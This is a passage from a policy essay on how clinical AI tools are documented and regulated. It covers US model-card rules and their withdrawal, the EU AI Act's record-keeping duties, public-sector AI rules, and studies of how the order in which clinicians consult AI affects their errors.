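| Identity and output | 4 | Developer, funder, the value the tool produces, and whether it is a prediction, recommendation or something else | When and how the output reaches the user |
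| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision | Whether users form their own view first, and what happens when they disagree with the tool |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid, known risks and limitations | When staff must refer a case to someone else |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | Who was included, use of demographic variables, how representative and relevant the data are | How local staff select or enter the inputs |
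| Fairness in development | 2 | Steps to make the output fair and to reduce bias | Whether users override the tool more for some groups |
| External validation | 4 | Where, by whom, on which patients and how somebody tested the tool on outside data | Whether people took part in the test |
| Performance figures | 5 | Validity and fairness on familiar and outside data, and references to studies of outcomes | Errors of the person alone and of person and tool together |
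| Monitoring | 4 | How often somebody checks validity and fairness, and results on local data | Override rates and changes in user behaviour |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance | Changes that the deployer makes to the protocol |

The validation headings address a real problem, because a hospital that sees only the developer's figures can expect a product to perform better than it does. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an outside test of a sepsis model that many US hospitals had already installed. The developer had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the outside test, at a Michigan medical centre, the model scored 0.63.

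Two of the 31 attributes come close to describing joint use. One is the tool's intended role, such as whether it informs a clinician's decision or replaces it. But "informs" doesn't distinguish between a dermatologist who records her own verdict before seeing the AI's and one who sees the AI's first. The other is the list of outcome studies. A trial that found fewer deaths when nurses received sepsis alerts would be evidence about nurses and alerts together. However, HTI-1 allows the software to show that outcome studies, external validation and results on local data are unavailable, so a card can comply with the rule without providing its most useful information.

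None of the 31 attributes covers the skin clinic's 120 and 85 errors. A hospital could add its own figure for the AI alone, because the software must let authorised users record and change attributes, but nobody has to add the other two counts.

A scheduling tool in California shows why this can matter even if the card is accurate. The University of California San Francisco used an algorithm to predict which patients would miss their appointments, so that staff could book a second patient into the same slot. Poor and marginalised patients were double-booked more often than others. The California Department of Justice attributes this to bias in the data, and a card might have given some warning of that. But the harm also came from how staff used the prediction. With the same scores and the same developer's card, the clinic could have decided whom to telephone the day before or who needed help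 with transport, which would have benefited the patients with high scores.

### The Coalition for Health AI's card and checklist

The Coalition for Health AI, an association that includes health systems and technology companies, has written an "applied model card" for documenting products and a longer checklist. The coalition likens the card to a nutrition label, and it covers much the same ground as the HTI-1 attributes. According to the California letter, the coalition introduced the card in 36 health systems in 2025, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial.

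The Coalition for Health AI's *Assurance Reporting Checklist (ARC) for Trustworthy Health AI* (2024, draft version 0.3) comes closer to documenting people and AI together. It has four checkpoints, which fall at the planning stage, before a pilot, before large-scale use and after full deployment. The deployer repeats the last one at intervals for as long as the system is in use. At each checkpoint, a "reporter" collects evidence on a series of yes-or-no criteria, and a "reviewer" judges whether the evidence is good enough. Neither HTI-1 nor an ordinary model card includes such a reviewer.

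The draft illustrates the procedure with a tool that predicts severe asthma attacks in children. The reporter writes that emergency admissions fell after the tool was introduced, but that Black patients had more admissions than other groups at the same risk threshold. The reviewer marks the fairness criterion as only partly met and asks which threshold the team chose and why. A card written at release could not have answered these questions, because they concern the tool in use.

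The checklist's clinical risk grades, which run from I to IV, also depend on the AI's role. For a serious condition, a system whose output amounts to the diagnosis is graded III, while one that only informs the clinician is graded I. The skin clinic's AI could move between these roles without any change to its code. If staff stopped looking closely at lesions that the AI classified as benign, its role would move towards level III, but its documented grade would probably stay at I.

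The coalition surveyed its community, discussed the results, and mostly kept items that at least half of the respondents rated "extremely important". Expert ratings are a reasonable starting point but weak evidence of feasibility, and the draft acknowledges that organisations may not yet be able to meet every standard. It also doesn't specify which duties belong to the developer and which to the deployer. This is flexible, but a hospital and its vendor could both complete the early checkpoints in good faith and still leave the product unmonitored because each assumed the other would monitor it.

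### Why ONC withdrew the requirement

In December 2025, ONC proposed to end the source-attribute duty. Its final rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026, removes both that duty and the risk-management duty. According to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few amendments that take effect on 1 January. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the December date for the AI provisions, so the 31 attributes are still a legal requirement for certified software in early December 2026.

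ONC's main complaint was that vendors had to build and maintain something that hardly anyone seemed to use. ONC wrote in the proposal, as quoted in the California letter, that "most clinical users lack the time or technical background" to engage with the attributes. It knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed one. It also found no published research showing that the attributes had helped health organisations evaluate AI or use it well.

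This objection is serious. A clinician on a busy ward has no use for a training set's inclusion criteria when an alert appears, and could do little about them if she read them. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, explains that the vendor has to build a screen for every predictive tool and update it with each release. The engineers who do this could be improving the tool instead. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, argues more broadly that lower compliance costs will let more developers enter the market, which would give hospitals more products to choose from. A fixed documentation cost probably does hurt a small firm with one good algorithm more than it hurts a large vendor.

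The duty also applied only to developers of certified software, so technology companies that sold similar AI to the same hospitals outside the certification programme could ignore it. Certified vendors told ONC that this was "unacceptable". This unevenness also weakens the argument that reporting helps hospitals compare products, because a hospital choosing between its record vendor's sepsis alert and a start-up's might have a full card for one and only a brochure for the other. The California Department of Justice replies that certification influences the whole industry because nearly all hospitals use certified software. That may be so, but the unevenness is as good a reason to extend the duty as to abolish it. ONC could not easily extend it to companies that never apply for certification, so removal was the simpler remedy.

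Finally, ONC considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare.

The savings estimate is less persuasive than it looks because it covers the whole of HTI-5. HHS expects the rule to save $108.1 million a year from 2027 onwards. If that saving lasts for ever and HHS discounts the future at 7% a year, the total is worth about $1.55 billion today (108.1 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1,544). The rule removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven others, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The AI provisions are a revision to one of those seven, so the $1.55 billion is not an estimate of what model cards cost.

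The estimated savings also hardly depend on how many criteria ONC removes. HHS expected the proposal, which would have removed 34 criteria, to save $1.53 billion. The final rule keeps 20 of those criteria and supposedly saves slightly more. Either the 20 cost almost nothing to comply with or HHS changed how it estimated savings. Either way, readers cannot work out the cost of a single provision from the total. Gayed reports that ONC described the AI requirements as affecting a relatively limited group of developers. If so, the total cost of those requirements was presumably limited too.

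### The readers ONC did not count

A large majority of the public comments on this part of the proposal opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters argued that ONC was focusing on the wrong readers, because the cards mainly served hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. For example, a committee might read a card once, see that the developer trained the tool only on adults, and decide against using it in the children's ward. The card would have served its purpose even though no clinician opened it and a log of bedside clicks recorded none.

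There is some evidence that committees did use the attributes. *ONC HTI-1*, an appendix to an online guide, reports that several major academic medical centres adopted the model-card format for their AI governance because of the rule. The guide's intake checklist requires the attributes for clinical AI tools. The California Department of Justice had also spoken to providers who wanted understandable and comprehensive information from vendors.

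The letter's other evidence is weaker. It cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. The respondents, who included technology companies and academics, were members of an organisation that promotes transparency, and almost anybody would call transparency important when doing so commits them to nothing. The letter gives no example of a hospital that rejected or repaired a tool because of a source attribute. It also mentions that Texas settled with a healthcare AI developer over false claims to providers. That supports regulating vendors, but it is also a reason for caution about the cards, which vendors would write.

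Neither side has shown whether the cards led to better purchases or safer care. ONC reached its conclusion early, when the duty had been in force for less than a year, and hospitals may buy a system like this only once in several years. It also made no visible attempt to survey procurement committees before concluding that nobody read the cards. But a government that makes companies spend money should have some evidence that the spending is worthwhile, and supporters of the duty had nearly two years by the time of the final rule to produce a convincing example.

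ONC also proposed to abolish all 13 certification criteria on privacy and security, but it kept them after most commenters objected. Gayed, whose investor newsletter also recommends a health-record vendor's shares, explains that healthcare providers feared they would have to verify the features themselves, and small and rural providers feared they lacked the bargaining power to get them into contracts. Gayed thinks ONC was sensible to keep a federal rule for security, which buyers cannot easily check, and let the market settle how vendors explain their AI.

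That distinction is hard to defend. A rural hospital cannot check either the make-up of a vendor's training data or the strength of its encryption, and its bargaining position is equally weak on both. The better defence of ONC's decision is that encryption failures do obvious damage, while the benefit of model cards is still unproven.

The California Department of Justice proposed a compromise: revise the cards where providers found them hard to use. Much of ONC's case was about the format, which put 31 items on a clinician's screen, and would not apply to a two-page document for the purchasing committee. Such a document would also have been cheaper for vendors. The compromise does not seem to have appealed to ONC, which removed the requirement completely.

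### Contracts in place of a rule

From 28 December, a hospital that wants the attributes will have to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write all 31 into the purchase agreement, require them again with every model update, and monitor the tool themselves, because no federal certification rule will make the developer provide the attributes or monitor the tool.

A contract could be better than the rule it replaces. HTI-1 gave every buyer the same 31 items, but the skin clinic could ask for what it needs to calculate its three error counts. The most valuable item would probably be a dated log of the AI's output on every photograph, with the model version. The clinic could match this log against its clinicians' first opinions and final decisions. It could also insist on notice before any update and on the right to try the new version on old cases. A vendor that wants the sale may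 well agree, especially if the buyer is a large hospital group.

Smaller buyers will do less well, and contracts lose most of the savings of a shared document. If all 300 hospitals in the earlier example negotiate separately, they still spend the 3,000 hours, plus the lawyers' time. Each may get different facts in a different order. If the contract makes those facts confidential, the next hospital cannot learn from them, and a patient who wants to know about the tool is not a party to the contract. Hospitals could solve part of this problem without a mandate by attaching a standard schedule, such as the coalition's card, to their contracts, but only if enough of them refused to buy without it.

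Many hospitals seem unready to evaluate AI tools. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that when HHS asked the health sector what it wanted from the government on AI, the answers included help with evaluating tools. Four months later, ONC removed one of the few federal sources of such help.

Nonalgorithmic also recommends that hospitals record how often staff override alerts or reverse outputs, and how long each review takes. Its example is WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for a treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not approved (22 of every 38). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the underlying records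 through a lawsuit.

This reveals a good deal about the process, and anyone responsible for the pilot would want to know it. It does not show that the AI was wrong 58% of the time, because the reviewers' approvals are not a reference outcome and the system may have been designed to pass doubtful requests to a person. Nonalgorithmic uses the case to argue for the old label, because the vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denied requests and the label disclosed who paid for a tool. But the HTI-1 attribute covers only who funded the tool's development, and none of the 31 attributes would have contained the 62%, the 84% or the vendors' pay arrangements. WISeR is a much better argument for recording what people do with the output.

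### Accreditors, the FDA and nondiscrimination law

Voluntary accreditation could give hospitals a reason to keep asking for documents. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. It covers local matters that HTI-1 left out, such as staff training and hospital governance. Hospitals don't have to follow it to keep their accreditation. If the commission required it, the guidance would have more force than the certification rule had, because it would directly bind the hospitals that use AI.

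The FDA reviews some of the same software, but not all of it. Under federal law, a decision-support program is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses other medical information, such as a patient's records.
- It offers support or recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so need not rely primarily on the program.

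The skin clinic's AI would fail the first condition in the US, so the FDA would regulate it as a device. But Nonalgorithmic points out that many tools built into health records fall outside device review. In January 2026, the FDA's revised guidance widened this gap in review slightly by relaxing enforcement for some programs that give a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

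The fourth condition makes an exemption depend on what the user can see. A developer who wants to stay outside device regulation has to explain the program's reasoning and evidence to clinicians, which is close to what HTI-1 required. But ONC has just argued that clinicians have no time to read such explanations. If ONC is right, the independent review on which the exemption rests may often not happen. The condition also requires only that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and whether they do so depends on the interaction protocol, which device law leaves to the hospital for any program that qualifies.

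The nondiscrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs. One of the 31 attributes gives exactly this information, so under HTI-5 hospitals must still try to find it out, but vendors no longer have to disclose it. The California Department of Justice raised this objection before the final rule, and it is probably the strongest point in its letter because it does not depend on how many people read the cards. A hospital can still ask the vendor, and a refusal would be a good reason to choose a different one.

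However, the rule does little to safeguard accuracy, because a sepsis alert that missed half of all cases in every group could satisfy it.

### Dividing the responsibility

The coalition's draft left open how duties should be divided, and the American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for US doctors, addressed this in an issue brief. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the brief assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against an AI harming patients when so much of the AI's development and deployment is beyond their control.

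The AMA has an interest in spreading the blame, but the division makes sense for record-keeping because each party would document what it knows. The developer would document the training data, the tests, the known limits and each new version. The hospital would document the interaction protocol, staff training and the results of its monitoring. The physician would record little beyond the decision and the reason for any override. The product document is only one part of this record, but nobody except the developer can write it. For example, a dermatologist can explain why she overruled the AI on a mole, but she cannot vouch for training photographs that neither she nor her hospital has been told about.

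## The case for reporting duties set by law

A hospital that dislikes a vendor's answers can buy from another vendor, but a man who has lost his benefits after a scoring system marked his claim as doubtful cannot take it to another benefits office. He has no contract with the agency or the vendor, so he has nothing to bargain with. *AI Act*, a European Commission web page about the EU law of that name, uses hiring and public benefits to illustrate why AI needs rules. People often cannot find out why a system produced its output, so it is hard to tell whether somebody was unfairly disadvantaged.

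A conscientious deployer will look after patients' interests to some extent, but their interests diverge when something goes wrong, because patients then need the record most and the deployer and vendor have the least reason to keep it. Suppose the skin clinic's errors rise after an update. If the record is voluntary, the clinic can stop counting errors and the vendor can let the old version's test results disappear, without either having to lie.

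A regulator with legal powers can demand files that vendors would not share voluntarily, and it can compare them. A hospital usually sees one vendor's file, and only if the vendor agrees. A regulator that obtains files from twenty vendors may notice that one tested its product only on sharp photographs.

A statute is also harder to withdraw than an agency's rule. ONC ended the source-attribute duty by issuing a rule of its own, while even postponing parts of the AI Act required approval from the member states' governments and a vote in the European Parliament. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

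### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act is the fullest example of reporting duties in a statute. Its most demanding rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is stand-alone systems used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already covers and that need an outside assessment before sale, including many medical devices. The skin clinic's AI would fall in the second group.

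*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the wording after changes in July 2026. The table groups the main duties by the part of the record they would fill. The Act calls the developer the "provider".

| Part of the record | Developer's duties | Deployer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction protocol | Describe the oversight measures that users need (Articles 11, 13 and 14) | For some deployers, describe how they use the system and carry out oversight (Article 27) |
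| Performance | Declare the AI's accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups (Articles 13 and 15) | No duty to report error rates |
| Monitoring | Plan and run the collection of performance data; keep logs (Articles 19 and 72) | Monitor the system, keep logs, report risks and serious incidents (Article 26) |
| Updates | Record versions, planned changes and later changes (Annex IV) | Revise the impact assessment, where one is compulsory (Article 27) |
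| Access | Keep files ready for authorities; register stand-alone systems (Articles 18, 21 and 49) | Tell affected persons about stand-alone systems; public bodies also register their use (Articles 26 and 49) |

The European Commission's *Annex IV* divides the technical file into nine groups, from design choices and training data to signed and dated test reports. The developer must keep the file available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Member states must decide how the file stays available if the developer goes bankrupt, when a voluntary record would probably be lost.

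The deployer receives a shorter document, the instructions for use, which include the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it, and the oversight measures. According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, developers of most stand-alone systems must also put the instructions in an EU database. The European Commission's *Article 71* makes most of that database public, so a rejected job applicant could look up the declared accuracy of the program that sorted her CV. Entries on law enforcement and migration systems, however, go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open, according to ai-act-law.eu.

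High-risk systems must also be able to log events automatically. The developer and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be far too short for the Scottish breast-screening programme, which has three years of follow-up, because a deployer that kept only the minimum would delete the AI's output before the reference outcome was known. The requirement to suit the system's purpose arguably means keeping the logs longer there, but a hospital would have to make that judgement itself.

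The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The design must also help these people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The Act sets part of an interaction protocol in one case. If a remote biometric system, such as face recognition, identifies someone, the deployer may not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The logs must identify those two people. EU or national law can waive the double check as disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities.

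For other systems, the deployer has much more freedom. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but lets it organise its own staff and resources when applying the developer's measures. Unless the instructions specified the order, the skin clinic could show dermatologists the AI's verdict before or after they form their own view, and Article 26 does not require the clinic to record which it chose.

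The fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 comes closest to a deployer's own account of its protocol. The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how often and for how long, who is likely to be affected, the risks, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if harm occurs. It must send the results to the authority and update the assessment if any of this changes. The duty applies to public bodies for most stand-alone systems, as it does to private providers of public services and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to sort CVs is exempt.

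The AI Act's impact assessment, public database, duty to tell affected persons and right to an explanation cover only stand-alone systems, so they do not apply to a hospital whose AI is high-risk only because it is a medical device. If the skin clinic were in the EU, it would have to train its overseers, monitor the AI and keep the logs. The Act would not require it to describe its protocol to a regulator or tell patients that it used AI, though other laws might. The impact assessment is the most useful record the Act requires of deployers, but it mostly excludes medicine, the field with the best evidence on AI-assisted decisions.

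### Accuracy of the AI alone

Article 15 requires the developer to declare the AI's accuracy in the instructions for use, but no article requires anyone to report the skin clinic's other two error counts, one for clinicians alone and one for clinicians working with the AI.

The technical file does include an assessment of the oversight measures "needed", but a developer could judge what users should have before any dermatologist has used the product. A developer can also warn users about automation bias without finding out how often they accept a wrong verdict.

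A strict regulator might find some support in the text for demanding more. Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds that suit the intended purpose, and allows tests in real-world conditions. A test without dermatologists arguably doesn't show that a system achieves its stated purpose of helping dermatologists decide. Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people. But a developer could reasonably reply that lawmakers would have asked for joint error rates if they had wanted them.

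The European Commission's *Article 72* is another possible basis for a reporting duty. It requires developers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, including data that deployers "may" provide. Overrides and reference outcomes would fit this description. However, the article doesn't oblige deployers to supply them, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform developers only "where relevant". A developer could therefore have a well-designed monitoring plan and still not know whether its customers' decisions were right.

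The Act requires nobody to report how well staff and an AI system perform together. Such a duty would have to fall on deployers, at least those with enough cases to measure this joint performance, because developers cannot know how every clinic's staff will perform.

### The timetable after July 2026

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

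| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product law can replace AI Act duties |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
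| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly after the relevant start date. The exemption covers a type and model, so selling one unit before that date also exempts identical units sold later. A vendor that sold its first skin-lesion program in July 2028 could still sell the identical program to a private clinic in 2032 without an AI Act file. This spares vendors from documenting old products retrospectively, but it also discourages them from improving those products, because an improvement may count as a significant change and trigger the full set of duties.

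Medical devices stay within the Act. The July regulation removed only machinery from the list of products to which the high-risk rules apply directly. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) names medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft among the sectors where the Commission can limit overlapping requirements. Under the official text, the Commission will do this through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block.

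The Commission may limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the technical file, the instructions, oversight and accuracy, but only where product law protects people at least as well. This power does not cover the deployer's duties in Article 26. For medical AI, the developer's part of the record could therefore shrink before it becomes compulsory, while the hospital's would stay the same. Device makers may in any case put everything both laws require into one technical file, which reduces duplication.

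### Public-sector records in the UK, Canada and the US

Three governments have rules for their own use of AI. These rules cover fewer organisations than the AI Act but often deal more directly with what people do with the output.

| Instrument | What it covers on human involvement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | How the tool fits into the decision process, what information it gives staff, what people decide and review, their training, and routes of appeal | Government policy; compulsory for central departments under a 2024 decision, with extension to some other public bodies |
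| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Whether the system assists or replaces a person, whether staff can override it, whether the department logs overrides, and when a person must decide | Treasury Board policy in force since 2019; a June 2025 revision gave older systems until June 2026 to comply |
| US minimum practices for high-impact AI | Operator training, human oversight and intervention, fail-safes, and human review of appeals | Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025; agencies had until April 2026 to comply |

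Records published under the UK standard have a short summary for the general public and a longer technical part. The entry on human decisions may be the most useful part for the benefits claimant, because it should show whether an official looks at every claim or only at those the system marks as doubtful. But the fields take free text, so an entry could read "A caseworker reviews each recommendation" whether the review lasted twenty minutes or five seconds. The standard also has a place for the model's performance, but it does not require a comparison with caseworkers alone or with caseworkers using the model.

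Canada's directive covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. A department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which rates the system's likely impact from level I to level IV. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The department publishes the assessment before using the system.

The Canadian question about logging overrides covers something missing from Ferrario and colleagues' fourteen-item list. The directive also requires departments to publish information on how effectively and efficiently the system meets the programme's objectives. This requirement is a better basis for joint reporting than anything in the AI Act, because a programme's results depend on the officials as well as the software. But a department could still meet it by publishing figures on waiting times and leaving out wrong decisions.

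The US memorandum applies when an AI output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on a person's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and offer people a way to appeal. If they cannot comply, they must stop using it or obtain a waiver from their chief AI officer. The threshold is a particular weakness for AI-assisted decisions because an agency can argue that the output was only one consideration among several. The only way to check this may be to count how often officials depart from the output.

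All three sets of rules rest on executive policy, which a government can change without a vote in the legislature. The US memorandum replaced one that was barely a year old. This flexibility has let Canada revise its directive several times as departments gained experience, but it gives citizens who rely on these records less security than a statute would. None of the three would help somebody refused a job or a loan by a private company.

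### Cost

In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission estimated the costs for a high-risk system priced at about €170,000. Compliance would cost the developer €6,000 to €7,000, and an outside conformity assessment would add €3,000 to €7,500. At the upper end, the total is €14,500, or 8.5% of the price. Each deployer would also spend staff time worth €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

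These averages understate the burden on small firms. A supporting study for the Commission put the cost of setting up a quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000 for a company without one. That would be a much heavier burden for a start-up with one product and four customers than for a medical-device maker, which already needs such a system. The estimates also predate the final text, which includes the impact assessment for deployers. In the July regulation, the European Parliament and Council accepted that the burden was heavier than expected, though they attributed this to delays in standards and national arrangements.

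One reply is that buyers share the cost of the file, as they do with a model card. If 300 hospitals split €14,500, each pays about €48, which is less than a lawyer charges for an hour. The July regulation also lets small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies use a simplified form for the technical file.

Human oversight is much more expensive. At €5,000 each, the 300 hospitals would spend €1.5 million a year on it. Good hospitals would presumably spend much of this without a law, since somebody has to check the output. But the missing joint performance figure is harder to excuse when the Act requires hospitals to pay for oversight every year and does not require them to find out whether it reduces errors.

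### Was the simplification cosmetic?

Raposo (2026) complains instead that the EU has admitted there is a problem but not fixed it. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the July changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only give the EU more time.

This is largely correct for records. The contents of the technical file have not changed, nor have the rules on logs, instructions and oversight. Besides the simplified form, deployers may now refer to their data-protection assessment instead of repeating it, and developers who conclude that an Annex III system is not high-risk have two fewer database fields to complete. People who want statutory records will consider this a success, because legislators gave companies more time but kept the duties. The shorter list that some companies hoped for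 would have to come from the delegated acts.

One substantive change to the Act is that developers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They must instead take measures to support staff in learning about it, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The people who oversee high-risk systems must still have the necessary competence, so the change matters mainly for other systems. A deployer of one of those could now meet its duty by offering a course, even if staff learned nothing from it.

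### Duties before standards

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and oversight "commensurate with the risks". Lawmakers left it to technical standards to define such phrases in terms a company can test, and the standards were late. Many of the national authorities that are supposed to make companies produce their records, and to compare them, were late too. Companies can fairly object to the threat of fines for failing tests that don't exist yet.

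This objection has less force against documentation than against performance requirements. Where standards are missing, Annex IV lets a developer describe the solutions it adopted instead. The skin clinic's vendor can record how many photographs it tested and how many the AI got wrong without a European standard. But without a standard for which measures to report, one vendor may report overall accuracy and another the share of melanomas its AI detects, and the regulator can't rank them even if both reports are honest.

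Human oversight will probably be the hardest part to standardise. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a trade-off between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests of whether oversight works, which take more resources and depend on the setting. A regulator using a checklist would confirm that the skin clinic has a trained dermatologist and a working override button. To test oversight empirically, the regulator would count how many of the AI's errors the dermatologists correct in the 60 photographs that only the AI gets wrong. The guidelines that the Commission has to issue on Articles 14 and 26 could call for either approach.

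## Does the way people consult the AI change the result?

If the skin clinic's dermatologists made the same errors whether they saw the AI's verdict before or after forming their own, the clinic could leave the order out of its record, and a patient could learn most of what she needed to know from the developer's product document. The case for a joint record therefore depends on how much the protocol affects the results.

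Some of that effect is arithmetic. Ferrario considers a task in which an expert, an assistant and an AI each make a prediction, and the predictions are combined two at a time. Suppose the expert puts the probability of melanoma at 0.2, the assistant at 0.4 and the AI at 0.9. If the expert and the assistant average their predictions first, they get 0.3, and averaging that with the AI's prediction gives 0.6. If the assistant and the AI are averaged first, the result is 0.65, and averaging that with the expert's prediction gives 0.425. The results differ because the AI's prediction has a weight of a half under the first protocol and a quarter under the second. A clinic that excises at 0.5 or above would therefore operate under the first protocol but not the second, even though the initial predictions were the same.

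Doctors don't average this neatly, so the size of the effect in practice has to come from experiments.

### Five common protocols

| Protocol | Steps | Who can catch an AI error |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The person opens the case and the AI output together, then decides | The same person, who already knows the AI's answer |
| AI after the person's own judgment | The person records a provisional decision, sees the AI output, then keeps or changes the decision | The same person, who already has a view |
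| AI as second reader | One person and the AI assess the case separately; if they agree, the verdict stands; if not, another person or a meeting decides | The first reader, and then whoever settles the disagreement |
| AI sorting cases | The AI scores every case; one person reads the low scores and two people read the high ones | At least one reader for every case |
| AI deciding alone below a threshold | The AI scores every case; the service closes the low-scoring ones without a person looking, and people decide the rest | Nobody, until an audit or until the affected person comes back |

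A variant of the last protocol uses the AI's confidence as the threshold. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI did better than 78% of them on a standard accuracy measure, but seeing its output did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight. The AI's help worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the work, therefore proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing its output only when they are unsure. This proposal is reasonable given the findings, but it would need its own trial.

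### The same model in a different order

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Of these, 27 used a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. The other 43 wrote their own answers first, then pasted them into the AI along with the case and decided whether to revise them. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from gave doctors an average of 85% when they used the AI first and 82% when they used it second. Doctors without the AI scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%.

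The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of showing the AI second to 7.6 points in favour of showing it first, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9% better, with an interval from 1.1% to 16%. Everett and colleagues call the trial exploratory, so a larger trial would need to confirm this result before it could justify showing the AI first.

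The order also changed the AI's output. The AI had instructions to disregard the doctor's answers when listing its own diagnoses, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first and 3% of the time when the AI did. A doctor who asks for a second opinion this way may get one that repeats her own. The developer's accuracy figure would not show this if the AI was tested on cases without a doctor's answers.

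An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues used the same cases and scoring but gave doctors an unmodified language model. Those doctors did not do significantly better than doctors without one. The AI alone scored about the same in both trials. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to their structured procedure, in which the AI also compares its diagnoses with the doctor's and comments on both. The procedure may explain the difference, but so may the doctors' experience with AI, since a third of those in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

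Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the effect of order more cleanly, because their AI gave everyone the same output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's output with the image, and the others only after recording a provisional decision. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, and rarely changed their provisional decisions. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Deciding first took no longer overall.

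The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who followed it more closely did only slightly better because they also accepted more of its mistakes.

Two protocols can therefore have similar accuracy for different reasons. The table shows two ways the skin clinic could reach its 85 errors, 40 of which are on photographs that both the clinicians and the AI get wrong.

| | Own judgment first | AI first |
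|---|---|---|
| AI-only errors that staff correct, out of 60 | 40 | 25 |
| Clinician-only errors that the AI's verdict corrects, out of 80 | 55 | 70 |
| Total errors | 85 | 85 |
| Total errors if AI-only errors double to 120 | 105 | 120 |

The last row assumes that staff keep correcting the same share of the AI's errors. The clinic could choose either protocol while the AI works well, but the one in which staff defer less to the AI performs better when the AI gets worse. The model card would not show this difference because it would be the same for both protocols.

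### Results from 2026

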